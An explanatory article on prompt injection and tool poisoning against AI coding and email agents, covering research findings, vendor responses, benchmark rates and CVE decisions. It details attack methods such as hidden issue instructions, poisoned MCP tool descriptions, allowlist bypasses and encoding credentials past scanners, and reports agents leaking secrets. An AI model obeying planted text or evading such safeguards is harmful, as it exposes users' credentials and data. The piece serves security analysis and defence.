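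RyotaK, a researcher at the security firm GMO Flatt Security, also found that a customer who followed the warning and kept to the recommended use could still have lost control of the code. The agent published a summary of its work, and a planted instruction could make it reveal the job's access token there. The token had permission to write to issues, so an attacker could use it to edit other people's issues. The attacker could wait for a trusted developer to ask Claude for help in an issue, then change the text before Claude read it. Claude would treat the altered issue as the developer's own and could give away credentials for the whole repository.

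The default was itself insecure, and customers couldn't have learned this from the documentation. It said that automated accounts couldn't trigger the agent unless the customer allowed them, but RyotaK found that one of the agent's two modes could be triggered by any GitHub App, a kind of automated account that anyone can create. An attacker could have used this flaw against Anthropic's own repository for the software to change the code that customers' jobs load.

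Anthropic fixed this problem within four days of RyotaK's report in January 2026. It spent the next months on the other problems, turning off the public summary by default and making the agent ignore text that someone edits after the job starts. It rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total. LayerX got a very different response. Anthropic had promised Claude Code Action's customers a barrier against strangers, and that barrier had failed, but it had never promised to keep calendar text away from Desktop Commander.

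In June, Microsoft (2026) described another gap in Claude Code Action. The action could remove secrets from the environment in which shell commands ran, but its file-reading tool lacked that protection and could still reach the customer's Anthropic key. Anthropic closed the gap in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code. RyotaK says he has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, and he recommends against opening it to strangers at all.

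Anthropic advises Claude Code users to review commands before approving them and not to pipe untrusted content directly to Claude. Cline's job sorted strangers' bug reports, so it had to read untrusted content, and it ran unattended, so approval prompts were no help. The people who installed version 2.3.0 had even less control, because they hadn't configured the job and couldn't inspect it. Under this view, they can only look to Cline for an answer.

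### When the customer's settings don't hold

Even careful configuration works only if the product enforces it. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents, which they left unnamed because vendors were still dealing with their reports. They intercepted messages between the agents and their models, and studied the agents' code where they could. In five agents, planted text could run any command on the user's machine, and in four it could steal files from anywhere on the machine. Neither attack needed the user's approval, and all five were vulnerable in their default settings.

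Some vendors had chosen unsafe defaults. One agent ran terminal commands without user approval. Another let the model decide whether a command needed approval, so an attacker could plant an instruction telling the model that none was needed.

Other agents had sensible settings that an attacker could get around. One stored its approval switch in a project file that the agent could edit. The researchers planted instructions on a web page that made the agent turn approvals off and then run a command. Another had an allowlist of commands but only checked whether a permitted word appeared somewhere in the line. If the customer had allowed the harmless command `echo`, an attacker could get a command that deletes files past the check by adding "echo" as a comment. It makes little sense to say that these customers configured their agents badly, since they had chosen safe settings that the software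 let an attacker bypass.

Two agents could also be made to use tools that had been switched off. Lee and colleagues traced part of the wider problem to a gap in the checks between companies. When a model called a tool that wasn't on the agent's list, the interfaces of OpenAI, Google and xAI rejected the call, but Anthropic's passed it on. The agent might then run the tool if its developers had assumed that the model provider had already checked the call. The researchers noted that no standard specified who should do the check.

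Similarly, one agent let the makers of code editor add-ons decide whether their tools needed the user's approval. Of the ten most-installed add-ons that offered tools, seven didn't require it. A user could reasonably have expected the agent's own approval rules to apply.

Vendors accepted only some of the reports. Lee and colleagues list 15 issues, two of which had been fixed and assigned CVEs when they wrote. They write that another two were duplicates of earlier reports, but they mark three as duplicates in the list and mention a patch for one of them in a footnote. The remaining ten are marked only as reported, so vendors did not necessarily refuse them all.

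Lee and colleagues left issues off the list if vendors had called them intended behaviour and wouldn't fix them. They explain that most of these fell outside the vendors' security requirements because the user starts the attack, for example by asking the agent to read a web page that contains planted text. This may be why the agent that ran commands without asking has no entry, though Lee and colleagues don't say so.

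This is a poor ground for refusing. The user starts the agent only to search the web or download a project, which are among the main uses of coding agents. It would be fairer to say that a user accepted the risk if they turned off a working approval prompt, as Anthropic said of LayerX's demonstration. If the vendor shipped the agent with approvals off, the user may never have made that choice.

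## The view that the model must resist, and the frameworks that pass text through

Customers and agent developers rarely write the code that carries text between a model and its tools. That code often comes from a framework (a library for building agents) and from the standard software for MCP. When researchers told the maintainers of several such projects that attackers could send instructions through them, the maintainers replied that their code worked as intended. On this view, the code should deliver a tool's text faithfully, and the application, the customer or the model should judge it. If neither the application nor the customer does so, the only remaining safeguard is the model's ability to resist the instruction.

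This position makes engineering sense because many different applications share a library, and its maintainers can't know what each one is for. An instruction to send a file to an outside address could be an attack on one agent and the purpose of another. If the library altered the text, it could also break legitimate tools in ways their developers would struggle to trace.

### How tool poisoning works

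In tool poisoning, the attacker runs the tool server, whereas in the Pacman demonstration GitHub's legitimate server delivered a stranger's text. When an agent connects to an MCP server, it receives a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and notes on the inputs it needs. The framework passes all of this to the model. An attacker can hide an instruction in the description, the notes or the tool's output.

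Suppose a customer has one server for weather forecasts and another that can read files and send web requests. The forecast tool's description could end with an instruction to read the customer's password file and send it to a certain address "for compliance logging". Because the model reads tool descriptions while planning, it may follow the instruction even if the agent never asks for a forecast. It would then use the second server, which isn't malicious, to read and send the file.

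A tool's description is harder to screen than an email because it is supposed to tell the model what to do. An attacker can also start with a harmless description and change it after the customer has approved the tool, which researchers call a "rug pull".

Invariant demonstrated tool poisoning against Claude Desktop and Cursor in April 2025, according to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* by Farooq Shaikh and Biagio Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace. Shaikh and Montaruli presented the most detailed test of the attack so far at a security workshop in November 2026, along with the responses they got when they reported it.

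### Five reports and five refusals

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all.

| Software | Subject of the report | Reply | Who is left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP SDK, the standard code for building MCP software | Rug pulls | The protection is "host-side review of tool calls", not a notification that the attacker controls | The application that the user runs, and whoever reviews its tool calls |
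| LangChain | Whether data from tool servers is authentic | The library should pass information on as specified and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation" | Nobody named |
| LangChain | Missing checks on the inputs to MCP tools | "functioning as intended" | Nobody named |
| AutoGen, from Microsoft | A server changing a tool's input format | "the attacker must already control the MCP server", and AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted | By implication, whoever chose the server |
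| Haystack, from deepset | Tool poisoning | "trusted configuration behavior", not a flaw in the framework | Users, who should vet outside servers as they would any third-party service |

Shaikh and Montaruli interpret LangChain's replies as leaving the problem to model providers, but the words they quote don't mention model providers. Only deepset offered to change anything, promising to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

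One of the researchers' experiments supports LangChain's first reply. They wrote a scanner that checks tool descriptions for suspicious instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 descriptions from legitimate servers. Six of those nine were flagged only for mentioning another tool, as in "Use read_text_file instead". A framework with this scanner would therefore have blocked some useful tools and missed more than half of the attacks.

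LangChain's second reply is less convincing. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, one of its functions silently skipped the check that a tool's inputs match the declared format. Libraries routinely check formats, and doing so doesn't require judging what the text means.

The MCP SDK's maintainers had a point about rug pulls, since a dishonest server could change a description without announcing it. But a framework could save a fingerprint of each description and warn the user if the description later changed. None of the frameworks in the study did this. The check would only help against servers that start out honest, and those may be a minority. Infosecurity Magazine reported on a study by the security vendor Ox, which examined software components between July and October 2026. In its figures for MCP servers, 82% were malicious in the first version Ox saw.

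Microsoft and deepset can fairly say that a customer who installs a hostile MCP server has made a mistake, as with any hostile program. The comparison with other third-party services is weaker. A program that gets a forecast from a conventional weather service doesn't treat the forecast as instructions. But an MCP server's text can direct what an agent does with other companies' tools, so a customer who trusts a server to report the weather may also be letting it influence what the agent does with their files.

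Vetting these servers is also difficult. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Two-thirds of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where nobody else could verify the code. Prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the servers that Ox flagged, but that figure doesn't show how common these problems are among all MCP servers. Ox sells security products, so it benefits when the risk looks large.

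Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that no one at any layer of the technology accepts responsibility for agent security. The replies support this for the frameworks and the protocol's software. But none of the five reports was about a model, so the replies don't show what a model provider would have said.

### The canary test

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested whether frameworks add any protection. They ran attacks through 12 set-ups, using 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. Eleven set-ups used a framework, and the other used OpenAI's programming interface directly, as a baseline.

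In each run, the agent connected to an honest server with tools for handling files and making web requests, and to a malicious server with poisoned tools. The researchers put a secret in a shared folder and gave the agent a harmless task. They set up a "canary" server, which stood in for the attacker's website and logged every request it received. The log showed when data had actually left, whereas earlier benchmarks had counted the tool calls that models wrote without confirming that the calls did anything.

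The researchers counted an attack as successful if a request reached the canary or if the agent issued a tool call that targeted the canary or the planted secret. They sorted the successes by strength of evidence:

| Evidence | Runs | Share of successes | Share of all scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the canary | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached the canary without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
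| The agent issued the tool call, but nothing reached the canary | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| Total | 2,113 | 100% | 22.9% |

The plan was for 12 × 18 × 45 = 9,720 runs, but the 22.9% doesn't cover all of them. Another 237 ended in errors, and the researchers skipped 268, mostly because four of the set-ups couldn't run GPT-5.5. With V for successful attacks and R for runs in which the agent resisted, the attack success rate is:

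V / (V + R) = 2,113 / (2,113 + 7,102) = 2,113 / 9,215 = 22.9%

The missing runs make little difference. Counting every error as resistance would lower the rate to 22.4%, and counting every error as a successful attack would raise it to 24.9%.

The definition of success matters much more. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs with the weakest evidence, the agent had called one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call and returned a dummy reply. These runs shouldn't be dismissed, because a real attacker would have received whatever the call contained, but we can't tell from the count whether that included the secret. In another 290 runs, the agent read the planted file without sending anything. The 22.9% is therefore a fair measure of how often agents acted on the planted instructions, while confirmed theft of the secret occurred in 2.8% of scored runs.

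### Why most frameworks scored about the same

Nine of the 12 set-ups, including the baseline with no framework (25.3%), had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, so most frameworks provided little or no protection.

Shaikh and Montaruli compared the nine frameworks with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the observed counts are from those expected if the choice of framework made no difference. The result was 3.30 (p = 0.91), so chance alone would produce differences at least this large 91% of the time. The researchers treat this as descriptive because the test assumes independent runs, and theirs repeated the same models and scenarios.

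AG2 and Pydantic AI did better than the other frameworks, though neither inspected the text for attacks. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6%. It does not load two tools with the same name, and 14 of the scenarios reused the name of a legitimate tool. This blocked 250 runs before the model received any input. Without those runs, its rate would be 25.0%, about the same as the rest.

AG2 had a rate of 4.6%, and no request from it reached the canary. The models still wrote the malicious calls, but AG2's software rarely carried them out. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 for security based on this evidence. They didn't measure how well the agents worked without an attack, so AG2 may have been just as bad at carrying out legitimate requests.

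The framework smolagents did worst, at 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code and does little to check the resulting calls. The researchers think this gets around training that taught models to be wary of tools in the usual format.

The researchers' test code may account for some of the similarity among the other frameworks. In four of them, including LangChain, the connection failed or lost a tool when two tools had the same name. To run the test, the researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version, which favoured the attacker in up to 14 of the 45 scenarios. An agent without the researchers' code might have stopped or used the legitimate tool.

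The averages also hide differences between models. The success rate against Meta's Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar set-ups, so a customer using that model would have good reason to care about the framework. The researchers' reading of the code is firmer evidence than the averages. They found where each framework passes a tool's description to the model, and none of the frameworks checked the description's content.

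### How much depended on the model

Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of scored runs against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (2 of 465), 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% against GPT-5.5 and 49.7% against Amazon's Nova Pro (245 of 493). These results are the best evidence for the maintainers' view that the model must resist injection. A customer could reduce the risk by a factor of more than 100 by switching from Nova Pro to Claude Fable 5, whereas changing the framework would usually achieve little.

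Newer models aren't always safer. Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks better than its older ones, but the attack success rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. A model can also identify text as a prompt injection and still follow its instructions, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in 4 of its 10 failures.

Some models may also have low rates because they are too poor at using tools to carry out an attack, rather than because they resist it. This could explain why Google's small Gemma 3 27B scored 4.1%, much better than GPT-5.5. Shaikh and Montaruli also acknowledge that they took their scenarios from published techniques. Models may have encountered similar attacks in training, so they could do worse against new ones.

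Even if the low rates are genuine, customers can't count on them to last. Shaikh and Montaruli write that no model provider offers a service-level agreement, a contractual promise of performance, for resistance to injection. Eight of the 18 model names didn't specify a dated version, so a customer could keep using the same name and get a different model. On 9 November 2026, days before the workshop, Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5, the most resistant model in the study (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A developer who chose Fable 5 for its 0.4% rate would need to repeat the test before assuming the new model was as resistant.

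### What model providers publish about resistance

Model providers do accept part of the job. They train models to resist injection and publish some results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These results are hard to compare because the conditions vary so much:

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect injection test, one attempt | 0.2% | Anthropic |
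| Claude Opus 5 | The same test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same test, 15 attempts | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injections by OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser test, without extra safeguards | 3.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser test of 129 scenarios, with extra safeguards | 0% | Anthropic |

Gray Swan's test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and graphical interfaces, according to TheSpaceLab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Allowing 15 attempts instead of one raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 tenfold.

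The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.05% and 20.0%, differ by a factor of 400, but both could be correct. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how OpenAI trains an automated attacker, GPT-Red, alongside defender models. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one for resisting and still finishing their task. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train the models it releases, so the 0.05% is GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate against an attacker whose methods had helped train it. That figure is also for direct injections, whereas a poisoned tool is an indirect one. The 20.0% comes from a competitor's system card, though Gray Swan designed the test.

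The browser results for Opus 5 also show that Anthropic doesn't rely on the model alone. According to The Decoder, the zero holds only in products with Auto Mode turned on. Auto Mode scans incoming content for hidden instructions before the model reads it and can block dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, the smaller Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5, at 0.93%, although it did worse on Gray Swan's test. A developer who connects Opus 5 to tools through LangChain would presumably have to supply similar safeguards. The best published result gives some support to Invariant's argument that training the model is not enough.

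Providers also can't show that a model is safe just by training it on more attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* covers an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They retrained one version of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool, and another version on 4,282 from a second tool. They then tried new attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. At worst, the version trained on more attacks failed on 19 tasks and the other failed on 11.

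The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four comparisons. They think this is partly because the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the model didn't learn much more from the larger collection. When they rewarded an attack tool for finding new techniques and trained models to check whether each action served the user's request, the models resisted much better. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

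Independent testing supports the claim that the choice of model matters. In December 2026, Gray Swan published a tracker covering models from several providers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that, within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that customers can download and run themselves. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, said that people who host such a model want it to behave reasonably by default. If it doesn't, telling them that the model should resist prompt injection does little to help, because no provider runs it for them or filters what it reads.

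### When the vendor writes the injection

In their replies, the maintainers assume that customers can tell which tools to trust. An incident in December 2026 tested that assumption. A service run by Alibaba Cloud, a large and identifiable company, sent instructions to customers' AI agents through the company's official command-line tool, which customers use to manage their cloud services with typed commands. The tool wasn't an MCP server, but the agent received the text as a tool's reply, as in some forms of tool poisoning.

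A developer using the name ZengLeiPro reported that his requests had begun to fail after about an hour of normal use. The Hacker News reported that some of them returned a block of English text instead of the usual answer. It told the agent to send back:

- the computer's login name, public internet address and the email address attached to the user's code
- the address of the project's code repository
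- the agent's name and model
- the agent's task, operating instructions, limits and tools.

The developer said his requests required none of this. He didn't supply it, and there is no evidence that anyone else's agent did. Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any data.

The developer also checked whether someone else could have inserted the text. The connection carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, and his computer had no extra certificate that would have let an intruder alter the traffic. IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入* reported that he got the same text from a different program when it identified itself exactly as version 3.3.4 of the official tool. The text disappeared when he changed the version number. He ran these tests only on his own machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the problem, but Alibaba Cloud's response settled where the text had come from.

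The company said on 2 December that an agent's frequent requests had triggered a security measure. It said the prompt was meant to help it analyse suspicious automated traffic, and that it would use the information only for security. The Hacker News pointed out that a single request with the right identifier also produced the prompt, so the company's explanation doesn't fully account for what the developer saw. His earlier heavy use may have left his account or computer marked as suspicious.

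Alibaba Cloud said it would take such countermeasures only with conclusive evidence of malicious use and would no longer deliver them as prompts. It could promise this because it had written the text. In an ordinary attack, nobody can expect the attacker to stop, so the other companies argue about who should have blocked the text.

The customer's position was much the same as in an attack. Vetting the vendor, as deepset recommends, would have shown that it was a well-known company with a valid certificate. The official tool passed on the vendor's text unchanged, as LangChain's maintainers think a library should. If the developer's agent had been allowed to act without approval, the model's judgement might have been the only thing that could keep his details from being sent.

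## Whether these flaws count as vulnerabilities and who gets told

Slack and the maintainers of LangChain both responded to reports of prompt injection by saying that their software worked as intended. If so, there is nothing to fix or announce. But if the flaw is a vulnerability, some company is responsible for it, and customers can expect that company to fix it and warn them. Much of the argument about responsibility depends on whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on how the attack worked.

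### The best case for each answer

A CVE normally names a product and a range of versions, and customers fix the problem by updating. Updating can't rid them of prompt injection, since attacks succeeded against every model in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. If every agent that attackers could mislead had a CVE, every release would carry one indefinitely, and security teams would soon ignore them. A permanent warning to keep strangers' text away from the agent might be more accurate than a patch notice implying that the danger had passed. OpenAI excludes model safety issues from its bug bounty for a similar reason.

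The main argument for calling these flaws vulnerabilities is the harm they can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* argued that someone who steals an access token through prompt injection can do as much damage with it as someone who exploits a conventional software bug. CVEs also help security teams, whose scanners check software against published lists of flaws and won't flag one that isn't listed.

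A company may also be able to fix a product even if it can't fix the model, for example by keeping passwords away from a model that attackers can trick. Vendors have assigned CVEs on this basis before. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot from August 2025. A planted instruction made the model edit a configuration file, which let the attacker run code. So there was no general rule against assigning a CVE to a flaw exploited through prompt injection.

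### How Comment and Control worked

Aonan Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (April 2026) describes how he took credentials from three coding agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The agents run in GitHub Actions, which starts automated jobs when something happens in a repository, such as a new issue or pull request. Customers store credentials in GitHub Actions for these jobs to use.

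Guan, a security researcher, planted instructions in pull requests and issues. The agents read them, executed commands on the machine running the job, and posted the results on GitHub, where an attacker could collect the credentials without running a server. Guan began with Anthropic's agent, then tested the other two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. These were demonstrations, and he reported no victims.

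Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed code changes for security flaws. *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* describes how the tool caught a flaw in Anthropic's own code that would have let an attacker run commands remotely. Guan found that the tool had a similar problem. It copied each pull request's title straight into the model's prompt, didn't limit which commands the model could run, and left the job's credentials within reach of those commands. Guan wrote a title telling Claude to list the running programs and their settings, which included the credentials. Claude posted the credentials in a comment as a "security finding". They also appeared in the job's log, where few maintainers would look.

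Google's Gemini CLI Action reads an issue's title, body and comments. The researchers added a section that looked like trusted content. Gemini then published its own API key in a comment, despite its safety instructions.

GitHub's Copilot Agent had more protection. It starts work on an issue only when a user assigns the issue to it, and GitHub had added three defences around the model. A filter removed credentials from the environment where commands ran. A scanner looked for secrets before the agent uploaded its work, and a firewall limited which addresses it could contact.

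Guan got past all of them. He hid the instruction in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display, so the person assigning the issue saw only a harmless request. The filter protected the commands Copilot ran but not the program that started them, whose credentials a command could read. Copilot then encoded the credentials, so the scanner didn't recognise them, and uploaded them in a pull request. The firewall allowed the upload because the agent has to send its work to GitHub. Guan recovered four credentials this way.

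### What each company called it

| Agent | Classification | Payment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Critical, 9.4 out of 10 | $100 | Blocked one command and updated the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Accepted, with no severity in Guan's account | $1,337 | Added warnings to the model's standing instructions |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | "Informative" at first, later an "architectural limitation" | $500 | No specific fix described |

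Anthropic gave the flaw one of the highest possible severity ratings but also told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". According to The Next Web, Guan reported the flaw in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the method could also steal GitHub tokens and raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 after confirming that it could.

Anthropic blocked the command Guan had used to list running programs, but he pointed out that another ordinary command would reveal the same information. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported that he thought the attack would still work in principle with a different instruction, though he hadn't tried a complete attack after the change. He thought Anthropic should have allowed only the tools a security review needs. He also told SecurityWeek that Google's new instructions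 didn't change which tools the Gemini agent had.

GitHub first closed the report, saying the problem was "a known issue" and that it couldn't reproduce it. Guan then sent evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026. It described the exposure as a known consequence of the current design, said it was looking for ways to restrict it, and thanked him for having "sparked some great internal discussions".

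Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that in the same month, GitHub published plans for Actions that included tighter limits on which jobs receive which secrets and a firewall for outgoing connections. The limits could reduce the damage from an attack like Guan's, but the firewall would help less because the data in that attack left through GitHub itself.

GitHub's explanation is the least convincing of the three. A company can fairly call a model's susceptibility to prompt injection an architectural limitation, but GitHub had written a filter to protect credentials, and the filter didn't cover the program that held them. The problem is still a vulnerability even though GitHub already knew about it, and because GitHub knew, it could have warned customers sooner.

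### What customers could have learned

The Next Web reported that none of the three companies had assigned a CVE or published an advisory (a public notice about a security flaw). Guan's post gives the severity of the Anthropic flaw and the payment and report number for each product, but no CVE. The Next Web also wrote that such vulnerabilities were "already being exploited in the wild", but it cited no real attack on any of the three agents.

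Anthropic did warn, on the introductory page for the code of its *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, that the tool "should only be used to review trusted PRs" (pull requests). It also recommended a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve jobs started by any outside contributor. A maintainer who followed this advice would have had a good chance of catching Guan's attack, because the planted text was in the pull request's title.

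The warning was easy to miss because Anthropic's support page for the same tool, *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code*, omits it. On that page, Anthropic recommends the tool for all repositories containing production code and says it will review every new pull request automatically. A customer who relied on the page could easily have used the tool on strangers' pull requests.

It's also unclear whether the warning existed before Guan's report. He wrote that Anthropic updated the documentation afterwards, and The Next Web reported a change to the "security considerations" section, but neither described the earlier wording. Anthropic had earlier issued a warning about Claude Code Action, but that is a separate product.

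The Next Web was concerned about customers who kept using old versions, which probably included only some users of Anthropic's tool. Anthropic's installation example loads the latest code every time the tool runs, and the project's page lists no numbered releases. Anyone who copied the example would have received the fix automatically. Some customers instead keep using one particular copy of a tool's code, a sensible precaution against tampered updates. They would have missed the fix and so had more need of an advisory.

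One of GitHub's default settings also limited the danger from Anthropic's tool, because GitHub Actions doesn't normally give secrets to jobs started by a pull request from a stranger's copy of a repository. Guan acknowledged this and said that some repositories override the default, but he didn't say how many. The default wouldn't have helped against the attacks on Gemini and Copilot, which came through GitHub issues.

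### The August flaws that received CVEs

Four months later, similar attacks on coding agents did lead to CVEs. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the companies' own repositories, with the agents in their default configurations. The findings became public on 5 August at Black Hat USA, a security conference.

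Hidden instructions in a GitHub issue could make Claude Code run an attacker's code and expose access tokens, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. Anthropic released several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316, as eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reported.

Google's flaw was in Gemini CLI, the program behind the agent that Guan had attacked. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* describes CVE-2026-12537 as affecting versions before 0.39.1. An attacker could use a specially written settings file to run commands before the program started its sandbox, the restricted area meant to contain them.

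OpenAI's Codex used two agents in sequence to look for duplicate issues. An attacker could make the first agent leave a file containing instructions, and the second agent would trust them. OpenAI released a mitigation, but the coverage mentions no CVE for Codex. PointGuard AI wrote that no widespread exploitation had been confirmed when the findings came out.

Only some of the flaws received CVEs, and how the researchers reported them doesn't explain why. Guan reported through Anthropic's bug bounty, and Anthropic also paid bounties to Meged. Publicity may have mattered, since a talk at a major conference puts pressure on a company, but no source shows that it influenced which flaws received CVEs.

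The presence of a specific coding error better explains which flaws were treated as vulnerabilities. Meged found that Gemini CLI didn't enforce a restriction the operator had set, which is an ordinary software fault. But Copilot doesn't fit this pattern, because its filter failed in an equally specific way. According to SC Media, the Gemini flaw rated 10 out of 10 let an attacker get credentials by reading the environment of the parent process, the program that had started the command. Guan had done much the same thing to Copilot, but GitHub called it a known consequence of the design.

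The strongest explanation is what each company had promised. Meged tested Gemini CLI with the settings that Google recommended for jobs handling untrusted text, so the failure contradicted Google's advice. Anthropic, by contrast, tells customers not to use its security review tool on untrusted text. The August products also had numbered versions, which makes a CVE easier to write and more useful to customers. But a flaw can get a CVE even when customers have nothing to install. Microsoft assigned one to SearchLeak, a flaw in an online service that it repaired itself, and GitHub could have done the same for Copilot.

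Meged's account suggests that a flaw can also come from how parts of a system interact, not only from a limit of the model or a single bug. He told Help Net Security that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" and that the vulnerabilities were in how the surrounding software decided what to trust. One part might approve a command because it looked safe, and another might publish the output by default. He considered neither decision wrong alone, but together they let secrets out.

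Guan also wrote that the injection was "not a bug", because an agent has to read issues and pull requests to do its job. He blamed the decision to put powerful tools and secrets alongside strangers' text. Both researchers therefore accept much of the vendors' argument about models but still think the vendors should fix something in their products.

### Email agents with CVEs and no fixes

A CVE doesn't guarantee that anyone has fixed the flaw, or even that customers know about it. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that read and manage email. Crude instructions to send or delete messages seldom worked, so the researchers disguised their requests as technical maintenance. An email might imitate a server's warning that the mailbox was full, then present forwarding private messages to an outside address as part of the fix.

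In controlled trials, this worked in 353 of 480 attempts (73.5%), compared with 4.6% to 8.1% for older methods. The researchers then tested 63 real applications with various models and email services and took over every one, usually within two attempts. They used their own accounts and invented messages, so no real user lost anything.

They reported the flaws to 67 vendors:

| Vendors | Contacted | Acknowledged the risk |
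|---|---|---|
| Agent frameworks | 4 | 4 |
| Email applications | 63 | 18 |
| Total | 67 | 22 |

The reports led to 16 CVEs. Because the flaws were still unfixed when the study was published, the researchers withheld the CVE numbers and the vendors' names so that attackers couldn't use them to find targets. The precaution is reasonable, but it leaves customers unable to check whether their own email agent is affected, so for now the CVEs mainly help the vendors track the problem.

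Only a third of the vendors acknowledged the risk, although some of the others may still have been reviewing the reports. The maintainers of all four frameworks acknowledged it, which shows that maintainers can accept a report of prompt injection even when they wrote neither the model nor the final application. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, maintainers rejected all five reports they received. The two studies tested different attacks, and Wu and colleagues don't say which frameworks responded, so the difference isn't evidence that any maintainers changed their minds.

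The study also provides some of the best evidence that application developers can do something about these flaws. The researchers built a defence that checks claims, such as a full mailbox, against the email service, then checks whether the proposed action fits the user's request. None of the 480 attacks got past it. Four general defences that changed the prompt or marked off untrusted text left the success rate at 71% or more. These results give reason to doubt the added instructions Google relied on after Guan's report, though the products and attacks were different. The result for the new defence also needs some caution, because the researchers designed it to stop their own attack.

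### What the bounty decisions have in common

The payments are a poor guide to how serious a company thinks a flaw is. Anthropic paid Guan $100 for a flaw it rated 9.4, but paid RyotaK $4,800 in total for several flaws in Claude Code Action that it rated 7.8. Google paid Guan more than 13 times as much as Anthropic did for a similar leak. GitHub also paid him, but maintained that he had found a known limitation. A payment therefore doesn't necessarily mean the company accepts that there is a vulnerability.

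Companies have been more willing to accept reports when one of their own protections failed and the victim had to do little for the attack to work. This pattern fits Anthropic's different responses to RyotaK and LayerX, and Microsoft's different responses to SearchLeak and the image leak Checkmarx reported. OpenAI addressed the Codex flaw even though it excludes model safety issues.

This line is workable, but companies don't apply it consistently, and it leaves them to judge their own promises. A company that promises less will have fewer vulnerabilities to admit. If Anthropic had never claimed that Claude Code Action kept strangers out, it could have called RyotaK's findings the customer's responsibility, even though the attacks would have been just as harmful.

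Meged thought Anthropic had treated him well and was right to pay, but he saw another problem with paying for each finding separately. He thought it implied the matter was closed when the underlying weakness remained. He told Help Net Security that Anthropic's patches closed the specific holes he reported, but that he could also tell from each patch where to look next. By the last round, he could recover secrets without connecting to an attacker's server or leaving anything in the logs. He preferred Google's title for its advisory, "Update to the Trust Model", because customers could see from it that the problem was structural.

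Meged's criticism suggests that customers need both a CVE to identify which version fixes a particular hole and a prominent warning about what will still be unsafe after the fix. Vendors who call prompt injection a known limit have a good reason to issue the warning, but not to withhold a CVE when a specific protection has failed.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Some of the disagreement is about the meaning of "vulnerability", which no experiment will resolve, but researchers could test whether a company can fix a flaw without a better model. They could replace the model with a simple program that always obeys the planted instruction, then check whether changes to the surrounding software stop the product from leaking the credentials. If they do, the company can't reasonably blame the limits of language models. If only a more resistant model helps, the argument that the flaw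 is a known limit becomes much stronger.

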